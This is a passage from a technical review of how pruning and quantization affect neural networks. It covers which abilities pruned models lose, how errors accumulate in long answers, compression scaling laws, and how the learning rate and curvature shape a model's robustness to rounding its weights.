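Heuristics should also produce predictable mistakes. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that language models write a sum from left to right and use only the next column of digits to decide whether to carry. For 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so this heuristic cannot determine that a carry from the units makes the first digit 4 instead of 3. Such cases are fairly rare with two numbers and more common with four, and the models' accuracy falls as the number of terms increases.

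One mechanism can work on some prompts and fail on others, so different failures on different inputs do not by themselves show that a network contains separate mechanisms. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. The models sometimes solved one version and failed another, but they used a core group of neurons for all three formats. Copying those neurons' activity from a successful version into a failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. The failures came from how the shared neurons responded, not from a separate mechanism for each format.

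The most informative experiment would be to delete two suspected heuristics, separately and together, and measure the damage on inputs where they agree, where only one applies, and where they conflict. The table gives the predicted damage for the earlier model, which compares lengths using a number rule and a unit rule, and for a model with two copies of an exact method.

| Which is longer? | Number rule deleted | Unit rule deleted | One exact copy deleted |
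|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kilometres or 3 metres | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 5 kilometres or 3 kilometres | Guess | Correct | Correct |
| 3 kilometres or 500 metres | Correct | Wrong | Correct |

Both models answer the first question correctly after losing either part, but not after losing both, so the parts interact in both models. Only the other two questions distinguish heuristics from copies. Nikankin and colleagues ran similar experiments, but they removed either one type of rule or a mixture chosen for each problem. They did not compare removing two types separately with removing them together. Overlap of any kind still leaves some parts of a network, such as super weights, unprotected.

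## What pruned models lose

Pruning can remove an ability, so that the model almost never gets a certain kind of question right, or it can make the ability less reliable. Average scores do not distinguish these two kinds of damage, but explanations of why pruning works predict them in different cases. If the deleted weights were idle, either because the network was too large or because training left them unused, pruning should cause neither. If the weights stored something found nowhere else in the network, particular abilities should disappear. If they belonged to one of several overlapping mechanisms, the network should mostly become less reliable, and fail completely only on inputs that the remaining mechanisms cannot handle.

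### Rare and ambiguous images

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for damage that average accuracy doesn't measure. They trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet without pruning and 30 more at each of four sparsities, so they could separate the effects of pruning from the ordinary differences between training runs. They pruned gradually during training, deleting small weights and giving the remaining ones time to adjust.

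| Sparsity | Accuracy | Classes affected unevenly | Images whose usual label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.68% | | |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

Removing 90% of the weights from networks trained on ImageNet lowered overall accuracy by only 4 percentage points, but the effect varied by class. In 637 of the 1,000 classes, accuracy changed by significantly more or less than overall accuracy did. The classes that did worse than average lost more than the others gained.

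The test uses a 5% significance level for each class, so about 50 classes would show a significant result by chance. The 68 classes at 30% sparsity are therefore little evidence of uneven damage, but 637 are far too many to be due to chance.

The images whose predicted label changed after pruning were already hard for unpruned networks, which got 39.8% of them right, compared with 76.8% of all test images. A panel of 85 people examined 1,230 images without knowing which ones pruning had affected. Of the affected images, 44% required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. Several objects appeared in 59% of the affected images, compared with 40% of the others, and 20% had a label that was wrong or that nobody could work out from the image, compared with 9%. Pruned networks were also more sensitive to altered images. At 90% sparsity, their accuracy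 was 40% lower in relative terms than that of unpruned networks on images with one kind of random noise, but only 8% lower on images with changed brightness.

Hooker and colleagues suggest that unpruned networks use most of their capacity to represent atypical images. This supports a qualified version of the spare-capacity explanation, in which the extra weights are surplus for typical images but not for rare ones. Consistent with this, pruning did less uneven damage on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, and affected just two of them even at 90% sparsity. But a collection of heuristics could produce the same pattern if pruning removed rules that apply to only a few images.

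Pruning may also simply weaken all of a network's judgements by the same small amount. In that case, labels would change only for close calls, which are the images that people find ambiguous too. Rounding the weights to 16 bits left accuracy at 76.65%, yet the usual label changed for 2,019 images, about as many as at 30 or 50% sparsity. Many of the affected images are therefore probably close calls whose labels any small disturbance could change. The additional 3,000 or so images whose labels changed at 90% sparsity are better evidence that pruning removed something specific.

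### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

Language models can answer a question from what they learned in training or from information in the prompt. Using examples or facts from the prompt without changing the weights is called in-context learning. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) tested how pruning affects a model's ability to use each source of information. They pruned two OPT and two LLaMA models, with 13 to 33 billion weights, using SparseGPT without recovery training. The table gives the highest sparsity at which the four models' average accuracy stayed within 5% of its original value.

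| Task | Source of the answer | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz questions (TriviaQA) | Weights | 30% |
| Questions about well-known entities (WebQuestions) | Weights | 40% |
| Quiz questions with a helpful passage | Weights or prompt | 50% |
| Search queries with a helpful passage | Weights or prompt | 60% |
| Questions with a passage that gives a made-up answer | Prompt | 70% |
| Learning a simple classification rule from 32 examples | Prompt | 60 to 70% |

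The classification results look better than they are because a 5% relative loss is a lenient standard when there are only two possible answers and guessing scores 50%. If an intact model scored 70%, a pruned model could score 66.5% and meet the standard despite losing 17.5% of the intact model's lead over guessing. The questions with passages don't have this problem, because the model has to write out the answer. Performance on them also withstood more pruning than performance on the questions without passages.

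The task that tolerated the most pruning used passages with made-up answers, which a model can copy but not recall. So the tolerance doesn't seem to come from overlapping mechanisms, even though a model given a helpful passage can either recall the answer or copy it. One pruned version of OPT-30B did 9.7% better than the original on the task with made-up answers, perhaps because pruning weakened its memory of the true ones.

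Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern in smaller, unpruned OPT models, all trained on the same amount of text. On questions without passages, accuracy fell by more than 5% between the 30-billion-weight model and the 13-billion-weight one. With passages, even the 6.7-billion-weight model stayed within 5%. A small model trained from scratch has had no mechanism removed, so its weakness in recalling facts seems to come from having fewer weights. This supports the spare-capacity explanation and is consistent with the storage experiments, which found that larger models could hold more facts.

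Jin and colleagues conjecture that each independent fact needs its own share of the weights, while a small, general procedure can handle many kinds of in-context learning. They also pruned the attention and feedforward layers of LLaMA-13B separately. At 60% sparsity, pruning the feedforward layers lowered fact recall by 14% more than pruning the attention layers did, but there was no clear difference between the two in their effect on in-context learning. The feedforward layers hold about twice as many weights, so pruning them to the same sparsity removed more weights.

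### Small weights and hard tasks

In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) argued that apparently unimportant weights matter mainly for hard tasks. They compared easier and harder versions of the same task, varying the number of answer choices, the length of the passage containing the answer, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the amount of data available for fine-tuning (further training on one task). Deleting small weights did more damage as the task got harder. For instance, removing 14% of the weights from the chat model Vicuna-7B did not reduce its performance on multiple-choice questions when the prompt included five worked examples, but it did when the prompt included none.

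Part of this trend comes from measuring losses as a percentage of the original score. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest. It scores 70% when there are two options and 55% when there are four. If pruning reduces what it knows to 30%, its scores fall to 65% and 47.5%. The relative loss is 7% with two options and 14% with four, even though the model has forgotten the same amount. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yin and colleagues did not see the same steady trend when they rounded the weights to fewer bits, and several of their other measures of difficulty do not change the odds of guessing correctly.

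The paper also describes the damage as irreversible, because models fine-tuned after pruning did worse on hard tasks than unpruned models given the same fine-tuning. The result shows only that this amount of fine-tuning was not enough to repair the damage. The fine-tuning kept the deleted weights at zero, and the models whose performance fell most were fine-tuned on the least data.

### Why multiple-choice reasoning looks resilient

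More recent work fits a formula to such losses. Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, pruned ten models with 1.3 to 30 billion weights, at nine levels from 10% to 90%. They used SparseGPT to delete single weights, a second method to merge layers and a third to make layers narrower. They then fitted the scores with

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0\,P_0\,(1-r)^{\alpha}$$

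Here $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the original score, $r$ is the fraction of the model removed, $P_0$ sets the curve's overall level, and the exponent $\alpha$ determines how fast the score falls. For reasoning tasks, $\alpha$ was 0.22 and $P_0$ was 0.95. For question answering, $\alpha$ was 2.42 and $P_0$ was 1.45. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reasoning is remarkably resilient and recommend removing 60 to 70% of a model meant mainly for reasoning, but less than 40% of one meant for question answering.

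All five reasoning tasks are multiple choice, however. Two offer two options and the others mostly offer four, so guessing scores about 35% on average. The unpruned models averaged 62%, which is only 27 points better. If a model's score fell from 62% to 35% at 90% pruning, it would have lost everything these tests can measure. With $P_0 = 0.95$, such a fall requires

$$0.62 \times 0.95 \times 0.1^{\alpha} = 0.35$$

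and therefore an $\alpha$ of about 0.23. The reported value of 0.22 is almost the same, so it can't be taken as a sign of resilience. A much larger exponent would have required the models to do worse than guessing.

The table shows what the fitted formulas predict for a model with an original reasoning score of 62%.

| Fraction removed | Reasoning: share of original score | Reasoning: share of lead over guessing | Question answering: share of original score |
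|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 84% | 112% |
| 50% | 82% | 58% | 27% |
| 70% | 73% | 38% | 8% |
| 90% | 57% | 2% | 0.6% |

At the recommended 70% pruning, an average model would keep 73% of its reasoning score but only 38% of its lead over guessing. The first prediction for question answering, a 12% improvement, is an artefact of fitting this formula to a score that stays level and then collapses. Sengupta and colleagues recognize both problems, noting that scores approach guessing level beyond 70 to 80% pruning and that "a power law cannot describe a floor".

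The question-answering category has one task, CoQA, in which the model reads a passage and writes short answers to questions about it. Guessing scores close to zero, so the score has much further to fall. The passage contains the information needed, so the steep decline is not evidence that pruning erased facts. Sengupta and colleagues later removed layers from GPT-OSS-20B, an open mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, and found an exponent of 3.53 for CoQA but only 0.52 for CommonsenseQA, which also tests question answering but is multiple choice.

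### Small errors in long answers

*Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, by He, Sun and colleagues (2026), shows a clear contrast between choosing an answer and writing one. They removed either eight attention layers or eight feedforward layers from Mistral-7B-Instruct, without recovery training.

| Test | Intact | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 feedforward layers |
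|---|---|---|---|
| Five multiple-choice tests, average | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| Five writing tests, average | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| School mathematics problems | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |

He and colleagues trace the difference partly to the last step of each prediction, called softmax, which converts logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

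where the temperature $T$ controls how random the model's choices are. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, so what matters is how unevenly pruning shifts them. For small shifts $\Delta z$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and pruned models' predictions is about $\mathrm{Var}(\Delta z)/(2T^2)$, with likelier tokens counting for more in the variance.

Suppose pruning changes two tokens' logits from 10 and 9 to 9.5 and 9.7. The cosine similarity between the two pairs of logits is 0.998. At a temperature of 1, though, the first token's probability falls from 73% to 45%, so the second token becomes more likely. The cosine similarity between the two pairs of probabilities is only 0.86.

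He and colleagues describe this as softmax amplifying the error. But the example may only show that cosine similarity is insensitive to small differences between large logits, even when those differences decide the prediction. Multiple-choice tests depend on the same logits, but pruning affects them less because each question requires only one decision among a few options. The option letters were also usually not among the model's most probable tokens, and pruning changed the probabilities of such tokens much less.

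A model generates an answer by predicting hundreds of tokens, each of which becomes part of the input for the next prediction. Suppose an answer has 300 tokens and a single bad token ruins it. If each token is acceptable with probability 0.999, the answer succeeds 74% of the time. At 0.99, it succeeds only 5% of the time. This exaggerates the effect, because real models can sometimes correct their mistakes, but He and colleagues did observe errors building up. When they removed eight attention layers from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, its first prediction stayed close to the original model's. Its later predictions diverged sharply, because the two models were by then continuing different texts.

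Many small errors accumulating throughout an answer can make a pruned model's writing collapse, so a collapse doesn't show that the deleted layers contained the ability to write or do mathematics. The layers did contribute something, because deleting layers that did nothing would cause no errors. The pattern is otherwise compatible with all three explanations.

A pruned model sometimes solves a problem but fails to stop writing. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues removed 30% of the feedforward neurons from the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The pruned model still solved 68.7% of school mathematics problems, but 99.7% of its responses ended in repetition or failed to stop, often after a correct answer. Fine-tuning cut these failures to 22.8% of responses and raised accuracy to 80.6%, compared with 94.5% for the intact model.

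### Lost answers and rarer ones

Letting a pruned model try a problem many times can show whether it has lost an ability or become less reliable. In *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026), Song and Zheng gave several pruned models, without recovery training, up to 2,048 attempts at each mathematics problem and, in most tests, 512 at each programming problem. They distinguish accuracy, the chance of success on a single attempt, from coverage, the fraction of problems solved at least once.

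If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 512 independent attempts, and a model that solves it 0.1% of the time has a 40% chance. Coverage can therefore stay almost the same when the success rate per attempt falls from 100% to 1%.

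Pruning can make a model much less reliable at problems it can still solve. Song and Zheng narrowed the feedforward networks by 30% in GLM-4.7-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion weights, and looked at 14 programming problems. The pruned model still solved all 14 within 512 attempts, but its success rate on single attempts fell from 96.3% to 29.9%. Its average response also grew from 436 to 1,873 tokens, so it used nearly 14 times as many tokens per correct program.

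The 14 problems come from a group that the original model solved at least 90% of the time, so they are not typical. On the full set of 175 problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, the same pruned model kept only 59.2% of its original coverage. On HumanEval+, an easier programming test, it kept 94.4%. The pruned model could no longer solve many of the harder problems, or solved them too rarely for a success to appear in 512 attempts.

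The number of attempts matters even more for mathematics than for programming, because a correct number is much easier to produce by luck than a program that passes a series of tests. Song and Zheng used problems from AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that guessed at random 2,048 times would have an 87% chance of getting the right answer at least once. Pruned models do not guess at random, and some never got a single AIME problem right, but a rare correct answer is still weak evidence of an ability.

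What a pruned model loses depends on what was removed. Removing half the experts from GLM-4.7-Flash left its average coverage on four benchmarks at 100.4% of the original, while accuracy fell to 75.8%. Halving the width of the feedforward networks instead produced a model of nearly the same total size, but coverage fell to 18.8%. Removing experts barely changes how many weights the model uses for each token, whereas narrowing the networks reduces that number by almost a third in this model. Expert pruning may therefore do better partly because it preserves computation, and partly because experts duplicate one another.

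Song and Zheng also tested whether pruning makes every problem harder to the same degree. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 60% of the time, and pruning halves its average success rate. If every rate falls to 30%, the model can still solve all ten problems given enough attempts. If five rates stay at 60% and five fall to zero, the average is also 30%, but the model has lost the ability to solve five of the problems.

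The test simulates a uniform loss by keeping each of the original model's correct answers with the same probability, chosen to match the pruned model's average accuracy. A uniform loss would have left Qwen3.6-35B-A3B able to solve 92.1% of the AIME problems after its feedforward networks were narrowed by 40%, but it solved only 63.3%. On LiveCodeBench, coverage was 46.9 points lower than a uniform loss would predict. The damage therefore fell much more heavily on some problems than on others. This supports the view that the deleted units had performed functions the rest of the model could not take over, at least for those problems. By contrast, the half of the experts removed from GLM-4.7-Flash had mostly made it more reliable, as we would expect if the remaining experts could perform the same functions less well.

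Pruning can reduce accuracy more on problems that the original model needed longer responses to solve. Song and Zheng selected 28 programming problems that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had solved on every attempt and split them in half by the length of its original responses. After they narrowed the feedforward networks by 30%, accuracy fell to 65.0% on the half with shorter responses and 29.9% on the half with longer ones. Errors have more chances to accumulate in longer responses, but those problems may also be harder in other ways. Only about 2% of responses in the longer-response half reached the length limit, so running out of space does not explain most of the failures.

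### Features inside a pruned model

Pruning can also change a model's internal activity without much effect on its summary scores. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to describe that activity as a combination of a few features from a large list. A feature might respond to a topic or to words that begin with a particular letter. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) tested whether autoencoders trained on an intact model still worked after pruning. The table gives the average results for the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B at 50% sparsity.

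| Measure (higher is better) | Intact | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activity that the features explain | 0.876 | 0.778 | 0.851 | 0.828 |
| Removing an unwanted association by switching off features | 0.305 | 0.130 | 0.240 | 0.210 |
| Changing one concept without affecting others | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

Magnitude pruning reduced the first measure by 11% but the last by 79%, so an overall description of the activity can remain fairly accurate even when individual features no longer have their expected effects.

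Gupte and colleagues attribute the differences between pruning methods to how much each disturbs a layer's output. SparseGPT and Wanda are designed to limit this disturbance, while magnitude pruning does not take it into account. The results fit the idea that many weights contribute little to the output, but that a weight's size is a poor guide to how much it contributes. The middle layers degraded most even though the direct disturbance from pruning was smallest there, which suggests that errors had built up in earlier layers.

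These scores measure how well the autoencoder describes the pruned model, not how well the pruned model works. Both pruned versions of Gemma-2-2B scored fairly well but predicted text badly, with a perplexity of 212 after pruning with Wanda and 141 with SparseGPT. Because Gupte and colleagues kept the autoencoders fixed, a feature might also appear broken when the pruned model still represents the concept in a slightly different direction. Training new autoencoders on the pruned models would help distinguish lost features from ones that have moved.

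### Neurons that matter for one task

Siam and colleagues looked for neurons that serve a particular ability. They used models specialized in mathematics or programming, and compared each feedforward neuron's average activity on the model's own task with its activity on dialogue and questions about passages:

$$S_n = \frac{\mu_{\text{task},n} - \mu_{\text{other},n}}{\sigma_n}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{task},n}$ and $\mu_{\text{other},n}$ are the neuron's average activity on the two kinds of prompt, and $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of its activity over all the prompts. A high score means the neuron is more active on the model's own task.

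Removing the lowest-scoring neurons reduced performance gradually. The 7-billion-weight mathematics model fell from 94.5% to 85.7% after losing 20% of its neurons, and to 57.9% after losing 35%. Removing the highest-scoring neurons was far more harmful. The models nearly failed after losing 5% of them and got no answers right after losing about 10%, though their responses on the other tasks stayed fairly similar to the original models' responses.

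This suggests that an ability can depend on a small group of neurons with no adequate backup, which is evidence against overlapping mechanisms as a general explanation. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a worked solution or a program usually takes more tokens than a line of dialogue, so errors have more chances to accumulate. The test for dialogue and passages also measured similarity in meaning, which is a looser standard than a correct answer. Replacing the neurons' outputs with unrelated disturbances of the same size, as in the earlier work on image networks, would show whether the content of those outputs matters.

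Neurons can also be active without helping the model reach the right answer. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models* (2026), Jing, Kang and colleagues studied a model with 7 billion weights that writes out its reasoning before answering. They found that pruning lengthened the reasoning on problems the model could still solve and left it unfinished on problems it could no longer solve.

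Jing and colleagues compared long and short correct solutions to the same problems and found neurons that were more active in the long ones. Pruning by a standard score was less likely to remove these neurons than average, because the score measures how much a neuron contributes to the output, whether or not the contribution is useful. They chose up to a fifth of the deletions in each layer from these neurons. Compared with pruning by the standard score alone, this shortened the model's reasoning on two mathematics benchmarks and kept accuracy within 0.4 points. The deleted neurons had affected what the model wrote, but it could reach nearly as many correct answers without them.

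## How prunability changes with model size and training length

The spare-capacity explanation predicts that larger networks tolerate more pruning and that networks trained on more data tolerate less. Both predictions are hard to test because the number of weights, the number of training tokens per weight, and the training recipe usually change together. The recipe includes the learning rate and the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

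Pruning with SparseGPT harmed the 2.7-billion-weight OPT model more than the 175-billion-weight one. Meta trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger model had about 65 times fewer training tokens per weight. Pruning may have harmed it less because it was larger, or because it had trained so little for its size.

### A scaling law for sparse models

Li et al. and Rosenfeld et al. both reported in 2020 that larger models tolerate more compression. Sengupta et al. saw the same tendency in language models. The scores of OPT-30B and LLaMA-13B stayed nearly level until 50 to 60% of the model had been removed, while those of LLaMA-3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini began to fall sooner. But the two smaller models were also newer and had been trained on far more text per weight.

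In 2023 Frantar and others proposed a formula for how sparsity, size and data combine. Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Scaling Laws*, refined it and extended it to quantization, which means rounding weights to fewer bits:

$$L = \frac{a}{(mN)^b} + \frac{c}{D^d} + e$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, including those set to zero, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. A compressed network with $N$ weights has the same loss as an ordinary one with $mN$ weights, where the multiplier $m$ depends on the type of compression. The other letters are fitted constants, and $e$ is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset were.

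The researchers trained Llama-style models on about 20 tokens per weight. At every step, the training software treated the smallest weights as zero but continued to update them, so a weight could return if it grew. The table gives the fitted multipliers and the storage needed per original weight, assuming an ordinary weight takes 16 bits. The storage figures for sparse models leave out the space needed to record which weights remain.

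| Compression | Multiplier $m$ | Bits per original weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% sparsity | 0.871 | 8 |
| 75% sparsity | 0.622 | 4 |
| Weights at 4 bits | 0.923 | 4 |
| Weights at 2 bits | 0.702 | 2 |
| Weights at 1 bit | 0.466 | 1 |

At 50% sparsity, a network with 1 billion weights does as well as an ordinary network with 871 million, even though 500 million of its weights are zero. Each remaining weight is therefore worth 1.74 ordinary ones. At 75% sparsity, each remaining weight is worth 2.49.

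In this law, $m$ is the same for every model size, so a larger model doesn't have a larger share of surplus weights. (In most of Casper and colleagues' image networks, the surplus share did grow with width.) Larger models can still look easier to prune under this law. Suppose $b$ is 0.3 and the first term of the formula is 0.40 for a small model. Sparsity of 75% raises that term by 15%, to 0.46. In a model 100 times larger, the term is only 0.10, and the same sparsity raises it to about 0.116. The larger model's loss increases by about a quarter as much, although both models have lost the same 38% of their effective weights. A smaller increase in loss therefore doesn't by itself show that a larger model has a larger share of surplus weights.

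The multiplier also stays the same however long training lasts. Frantar and colleagues checked this with twice the usual amount of data, though only for two rounding settings. In summarizing the 2023 work, they add that the best sparsity rises with longer training, because dense models start to gain less from each additional token. A sparse network has more effective weights than a dense one with the same number of nonzero weights, and long training makes them worth the extra compute.

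All these models were sparse for most or all of their training. The law therefore describes what a sparse network can learn when training determines its connections, not how many weights we could delete from a finished dense model.

### Many rough weights or fewer precise ones

The table also shows that rounding weights does less damage than deleting them to save the same space. Rounding to 4 bits and deleting three-quarters of the weights both leave 4 bits per original weight, but the rounded network keeps 92% of its effective weights and the sparse one keeps 62%. Even rounding to 2 bits does less damage than deleting three-quarters of the weights. Most of what these networks can spare is the precision of their weights, as the storage experiments with facts and random strings also suggested.

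Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, asked how best to divide a fixed amount of memory between the number of weights and their precision. They used a multiplier of

$$m = 1 - e^{-P/\gamma}$$

where $P$ is the number of bits per weight. For their better rounding method, they fitted $\gamma \approx 3.32$ on models with 0.8 to 3.9 billion weights. They then trained three larger models that take up about the same memory. By this formula, 4 billion weights at 16 bits count as about 4.0 billion effective weights, 12 billion at roughly 4 bits as 8.7 billion, and 31 billion at roughly 1 bit as 9.7 billion. The 1-bit model also did best on tasks that require writing an answer. The multipliers themselves vary between studies, since this formula gives 0.31 for the 1-bit model where Frantar and colleagues found 0.47.

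A multiplier may not capture all the damage. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) argues that training with rounded weights leaves an error that neither more weights nor more data can remove. Suppose the best value for a weight is 0.25, the loss is the squared distance from it, and the network can use only whole numbers. When the rounded weight is 0, the gradient pushes the unrounded weight up until it rounds to 1, where a gradient three times as strong pushes it back down. The network ends up using 0 about three-quarters of the time and 1 the rest, for an average loss of 0.19, when staying at 0 would give 0.06. A scaling law with constant terms for this kind of error predicted losses with as little as one-eleventh the squared error of earlier laws. Weights that move in and out of a sparse network could cause a similar problem, but the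 paper studied only rounding.

### The claim that longer training fills a network

Two studies from 2024, one by Kumar and colleagues and the other by Ouyang and colleagues, concluded that compression does more harm to models that have trained for longer. Both rounded the weights of finished models and deleted none. As Kim and colleagues restate it, Kumar and colleagues' law adds a term for the damage from rounding to $P$ bits:

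$$\text{damage} = C\,\frac{D^{\gamma_D}}{N^{\gamma_N}}\,e^{-P/\gamma}$$

The damage from rounding increases with the number of training tokens, $D$, and decreases with model size. If the two exponents were equal, the damage would depend only on the number of tokens per weight. Since the damage keeps growing with $D$ while the benefit of more data shrinks, the formula implies that further training eventually makes the rounded model worse.

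This fits the spare-capacity explanation well. A model trained on more text has presumably stored more in each weight, so it tolerates less error in its weights. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, for example, stored more per weight when they were trained on each fact more times.

### The learning rate as a rival explanation

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, replied that these studies had not separated the effect of training length from that of the learning rate. Under the common cosine schedule, the learning rate falls gradually for most of training, so a later checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) has both seen more tokens and trained at a lower rate. Another schedule keeps the rate constant for most of training and lowers it only in a short final phase, so researchers can add tokens without changing the rate.

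Researchers rounded the weights of hundreds of checkpoints from six open training projects to 3 and 4 bits. The models had up to 32 billion weights and had trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. They measured the error as the percentage by which rounding increased the loss. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, the error rose early in training and then stayed fairly level for about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. When the learning rate started to fall, the error jumped far above its earlier level. In the OLMo 2 models, the error increased slowly under a cosine schedule and then sharply when the developers quickly reduced the learning rate to zero.

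Open models differ in many ways, so Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained their own. They trained a model with 160 million weights at a constant learning rate and lowered the rate at several points to produce finished models. These were trained on about 10 to 100 billion tokens, or roughly 60 to 600 tokens per weight, and all had similar rounding errors.

Higher learning rates also reduced the error with everything else unchanged. Peak rates of 0.001 and 0.003 gave similar losses before rounding, but rounding raised the loss less in the model trained at the higher rate. Stronger weight decay also helped, but by less. A model made by averaging several checkpoints from the constant-rate phase was slightly worse without rounding than models whose learning rate had been lowered, but at 3 bits it beat all of them.

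The reply is less complete for Kumar and colleagues' own setup, in which each training length has its own cosine schedule. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues reproduced the growing error with that schedule, then switched to a constant learning rate with a final decay. The growth disappeared in a model with 160 million weights but only slowed in one with 70 million. If weights fill up during training, the effect should appear first in the smaller model, which has seen more than twice as many tokens per weight at any given number of tokens. Training length may therefore still matter when a model has seen enough data for its size.

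The results make rounding error a poor measure of how full a network is, because a short final phase with few tokens increased SmolLM3's error more than trillions of tokens had. Networks could still be filling up during training, but rising rounding error is no longer good evidence of it.

### Why a lower learning rate makes weights more sensitive

Curvature offers a possible explanation. Suppose a weight is at distance $w$ from its best value and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the distance to

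$$w - \eta h w = (1 - \eta h)\,w$$

If the learning rate $\eta$ times the curvature $h$ is greater than 2, every step overshoots by more than the last, so training can settle only where the curvature is below $2/\eta$. Reducing the learning rate to a tenth raises this limit tenfold and lets the network move into more sharply curved parts of the loss. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes how the largest curvature in whole networks tends to hover around $2/\eta$. Real optimizers are more complicated, so the rule is approximate.

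Rounding to one bit fewer doubles the typical error in a weight, which quadruples the damage. If the curvature quadruples, each weight needs one more bit to keep the damage the same. The damage from rounding can therefore jump even if the network has learned few new facts. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured the sum of the curvatures in their 160-million-weight model. It stayed level while the learning rate was constant and jumped when the rate fell, closely following the damage from rounding.

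*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes the same pattern in the largest curvature, but a direct test of the cause was inconclusive. The test compared two training runs using SmolLM3's design, one with a constant learning rate and one with a learning rate that decayed from step 1,000. The curvature did not behave as expected, perhaps because the runs used different data from the original and lasted only 2,000 steps.

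*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes the learning coefficient from singular learning theory rather than curvature. The researchers estimated this coefficient for Pythia models, a family with public checkpoints, at sizes up to 6.9 billion weights. Models with a higher coefficient were usually less compressible, and for rounding the relationship was close to linear over much of training. In the theory, the learning coefficient matters more than curvature when the permitted increase in loss is very small. Rounding to 3 bits is a large change, so curvature could still matter more there. Pythia's learning rate also falls during training, so the effects of training length and learning rate are again hard to separate.

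### Applying the same control to pruning

Optimal Brain Damage predicts that deleting a weight raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, so higher curvature should also make pruning more harmful. However, deleting a weight with zero curvature does not raise the loss, and its curvature is still zero after being multiplied by four. A model should therefore tolerate about as much pruning after the learning rate falls as before if most deletable weights are idle, but less if most of them contribute a little.

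Nobody appears to have published this experiment, though it would be straightforward. Researchers would train a model at a constant learning rate, save copies at several training lengths, train some of the copies further at a lower learning rate, and prune them all in the same way.

The closest results are for other changes to the weights. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that higher learning rates and shorter decay phases left models less affected by later fine-tuning. Models trained to reach flatter parts of the loss were also less affected by rounding the weights or adding random noise to them. Pruning changes a weight by its full size, which may be much more than rounding or mild noise does, so the best way to train a model for pruning could be different.

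*Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares an equal average of recent checkpoints with one that gives more weight to the latest. The equal average removes more of the random variation between checkpoints, but it also lags further behind training. On OPT-125M, one average did better at 4-bit rounding and the other at 2-bit. In the paper's theory, coarse rounding favours the equal average and fine rounding favours the one weighted toward the latest checkpoints.

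The effect of longer training on robustness can also depend on the training recipe. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compared AdamW with Muon, a newer optimizer, on models with 30 to 100 million weights. It used a measure that closely tracks how well a model withstands random changes to its weights. Models trained with Muon scored higher after short training, but those trained with AdamW scored higher after long training.

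### A formula for the damage from pruning

In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (October 2026), Cheng, Wu and colleagues deleted the smallest weights across a whole model, without retraining it afterwards, and measured the loss on reference answers to mathematics, programming and general questions. They give losses in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. An increase of 0.01 nats lowers the typical probability of each correct token by about 1%, and an increase of 4 nats lowers it by 98%.

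For mathematics and programming, their formula for the increase in loss at sparsity $s$ is

$$\Delta L = A\left(\frac{s}{0.3}\right)^{\gamma}$$

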